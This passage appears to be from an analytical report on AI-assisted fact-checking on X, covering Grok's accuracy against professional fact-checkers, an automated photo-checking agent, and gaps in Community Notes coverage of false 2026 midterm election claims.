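During the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, professional fact-checks sometimes helped Grok answer correctly. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines a year of Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April, some of them on AI-manipulated content. Some of Grok's replies were accurate and cited such work. The sample can't show how Grok performed when no fact-checker had already checked the claim. Indicator considers Grok more right than wrong across many posts, but advises against relying on it for a single answer about fast-moving news or images of conflict.

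### An agent that checked 82 photos

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) is much more optimistic. Mike Caulfield, who has worked on automated fact-checkers for eight years, tuned a new agent on about 200 examples. In November 2026 he ran it overnight on 82 real and fake photos from X, some with misleading captions.

One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would go on sale in June 2005. Either fact is strong evidence against the story, and readers can follow links to both.

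Another picture showed the actor John Cena in a red floral dress. The agent traced it to a photograph taken on a film set in Australia and published in 2023, in which Cena wore a T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The agent found the same paper in Cena's hand, and the same truck tail light and white car in the background, in both pictures, which showed that someone had altered the original.

The agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark that some companies add to AI-generated images, so Caulfield checked a few pictures for it by hand, which took about 30 seconds. For a picture of President Kennedy having a back brace fastened, the watermark showed that someone had made or edited the image with AI, but not which part was false or whether Kennedy wore a brace. He did wear one, and the final check included this fact and linked to a real photograph of the brace.

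Caulfield judged the results himself and called them "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". The examples show that an agent can find obscure evidence and present it in a form that others can check, but not how often it makes mistakes. Nobody set the correct answers beforehand or reviewed all 82 checks independently, and the examples in the article are ones that impressed the tool's developer. All of them are false or altered images. The article does not separately report the agent's results on authentic photos, which matter just as much because the MSNBC error was a false alarm about a real video.

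Even if independent reviewers found no errors in 82 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. At that rate, X's Community Writer, which handled about 1,400 posts a day in June 2026, would produce about 50 mistaken notes a day for raters to catch.

Many of the photos were also old images, or variations on images that someone had already debunked. Caulfield points out that this is normal in fact-checking, and finding the earlier work is valuable. But success on such photos is weak evidence of success on new footage. Caulfield expects nearly all fact-checkers to be supervising this kind of process by mid-2027, and still considers human validation necessary.

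### Missing notes and hidden notes

A misleading post may have no visible note because nobody wrote one or because raters did not approve the ones people and AI writers proposed. The best-known figure on the 2026 midterms does not separate these two cases.

In October 2026, NewsGuard reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the posts it examined that spread false election claims (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims*, 2026). The AFP story in The Straits Times says that 13 posts had notes, which implies a sample of about 188. The posts spread 27 falsehoods, and 23 of these had no note on any post. One post said that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Elon Musk had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

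NewsGuard chose posts that it had identified as false, so the 93.1% is a fair measure of how rarely notes appeared on the falsehoods it was tracking, but it can't be applied to all political posts on X. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports a separate NewsGuard count of 382 appearances of the 27 claims across 12 platforms, 55% of them (about 210) on X.

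AFP's account does not say how many of the roughly 175 posts without a visible note had notes waiting for approval. X's public data could answer this, since it includes notes that never appeared. *Fact-check?* uses that data for posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Its figures can be divided like this:

| Notes calling the post misleading | Posts Grok judged false | Posts Grok judged true |
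|---|---|---|
| None written | 74.6% | 90.0% |
| Written but not visible | 18.4% | 8.4% |
| Visible | 7.0% | 1.6% |

Among the posts that Grok judged false, 93.0% had no visible note, almost the same as NewsGuard's figure. For four-fifths of the posts without a visible note, nobody had written one calling the post misleading. That share may differ for NewsGuard's election posts, because the posts Grok judged cover every subject and its verdicts may be wrong.

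Notes on political posts do seem less likely to be published. In the same data, 20.2% of posts about politics and government had at least one note, but only 2.7% had one visible to the public. For technology, the figures were 15.2% and 5.1%. So about one in eight political posts with a note had a visible one, compared with about one in three technology posts. This comparison is rough because the totals include notes defending a post, which X never displays.

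Studies that start from notes rather than posts can detect only failures to publish a note. DiResta identified the 29 Los Angeles posts from their notes, which excluded any post without a note. Fortune (2024) also reported an earlier count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, made almost a year before AI writers joined, which found that X did not display accurate notes on 209 of 283 misleading posts (74%) about the 2024 US election.

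AI writers can produce more notes, which can help when a post has none but helps much less when raters are deadlocked. Thirteen of the notes on the Los Angeles rumour came from AI writers. All thirteen failed, and another would probably have failed too.

Agreement on political posts is still possible. About a quarter of the 1,669 visible notes that Mantzarlis collected from Meta's platforms before the midterms were about US politics, and some corrected politicians' claims. But many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

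Recording what happens to each post is one way to distinguish these failures in future. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* reports how many posts its AI writer saw, how many were on its subject, and how many notes it drafted and submitted. Most posts drop out at the first filter because the writer covers only US politics and elections. Without such a record, an outsider could easily mistake a decision not to cover a subject for a failure to find evidence.

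### Asking Grok directly

X users can also bypass Community Notes by replying to a post with "@grok is this true?". Grok answers in the thread without anyone rating the answer first. A September 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counts 1,555,275 such English-language requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

Grok's main advantage is speed. In *Fact-check?*, its median reply took 59 seconds. For posts that eventually had a visible note, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. There were about 30 Grok answers for every post with a visible note.

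Speed is less useful when reliable evidence doesn't exist yet, as Grok's first answers about the Los Angeles count showed. A Community Note also reaches more people, because X displays it to everyone who sees the post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, in *Asking Grok* (2026), found that Grok's replies often had small audiences. They also found that only 11.2% of the posts people asked Grok about had received a request for a note, so the two systems mostly cover different posts.

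Grok can also publicly confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes can't do. In the *Fact-check?* sample, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true among those on which it gave a clear verdict. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, but X's rules kept all these notes hidden from the public.

The best evidence on Grok's accuracy comes from a study by Renault and colleagues that compares it with professional fact-checkers. In an early version of the study, Grok agreed with fact-checkers on 54.5% of 100 sampled posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In the September 2026 version, which used 188 posts, the agreement rates were nearly equal, at 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers.

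Grok-3 therefore came about as close to a professional's rating as another professional did. It disagreed with the professionals on 42.1% of posts, and they disagreed with each other on about 40%, so its disagreements weren't necessarily errors. Some were probably matters of degree, because the ratings allow for answers between true and false. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both checked, but gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6%.

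Those posts are from 2025. For early 2026, *Fact-check?* compares Grok's verdicts with Perplexity's on several hundred posts. Excluding posts Perplexity could not resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This shows that Grok was not simply accepting or rejecting every claim. The agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since two models that find the same mistaken source can make the same error.

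Grok's answers are often difficult to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. A Community Note, by contrast, must include a link. Grok declined to answer for only 2.1% of the posts, but gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0%.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that chatbots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that an answer came from Grok, their reactions differed by party, but this did not happen with Perplexity. On X, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. A chatbot can answer without raters having to agree, but readers' politics can still affect whether they accept the answer.

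Grok may also draw effort away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou, who used three months of data to project how the programme would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's arrival, note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and other changes on X could have contributed. But if people stop requesting notes because Grok has already answered them, AI note writers would also be affected, since they rely on those requests to find posts.
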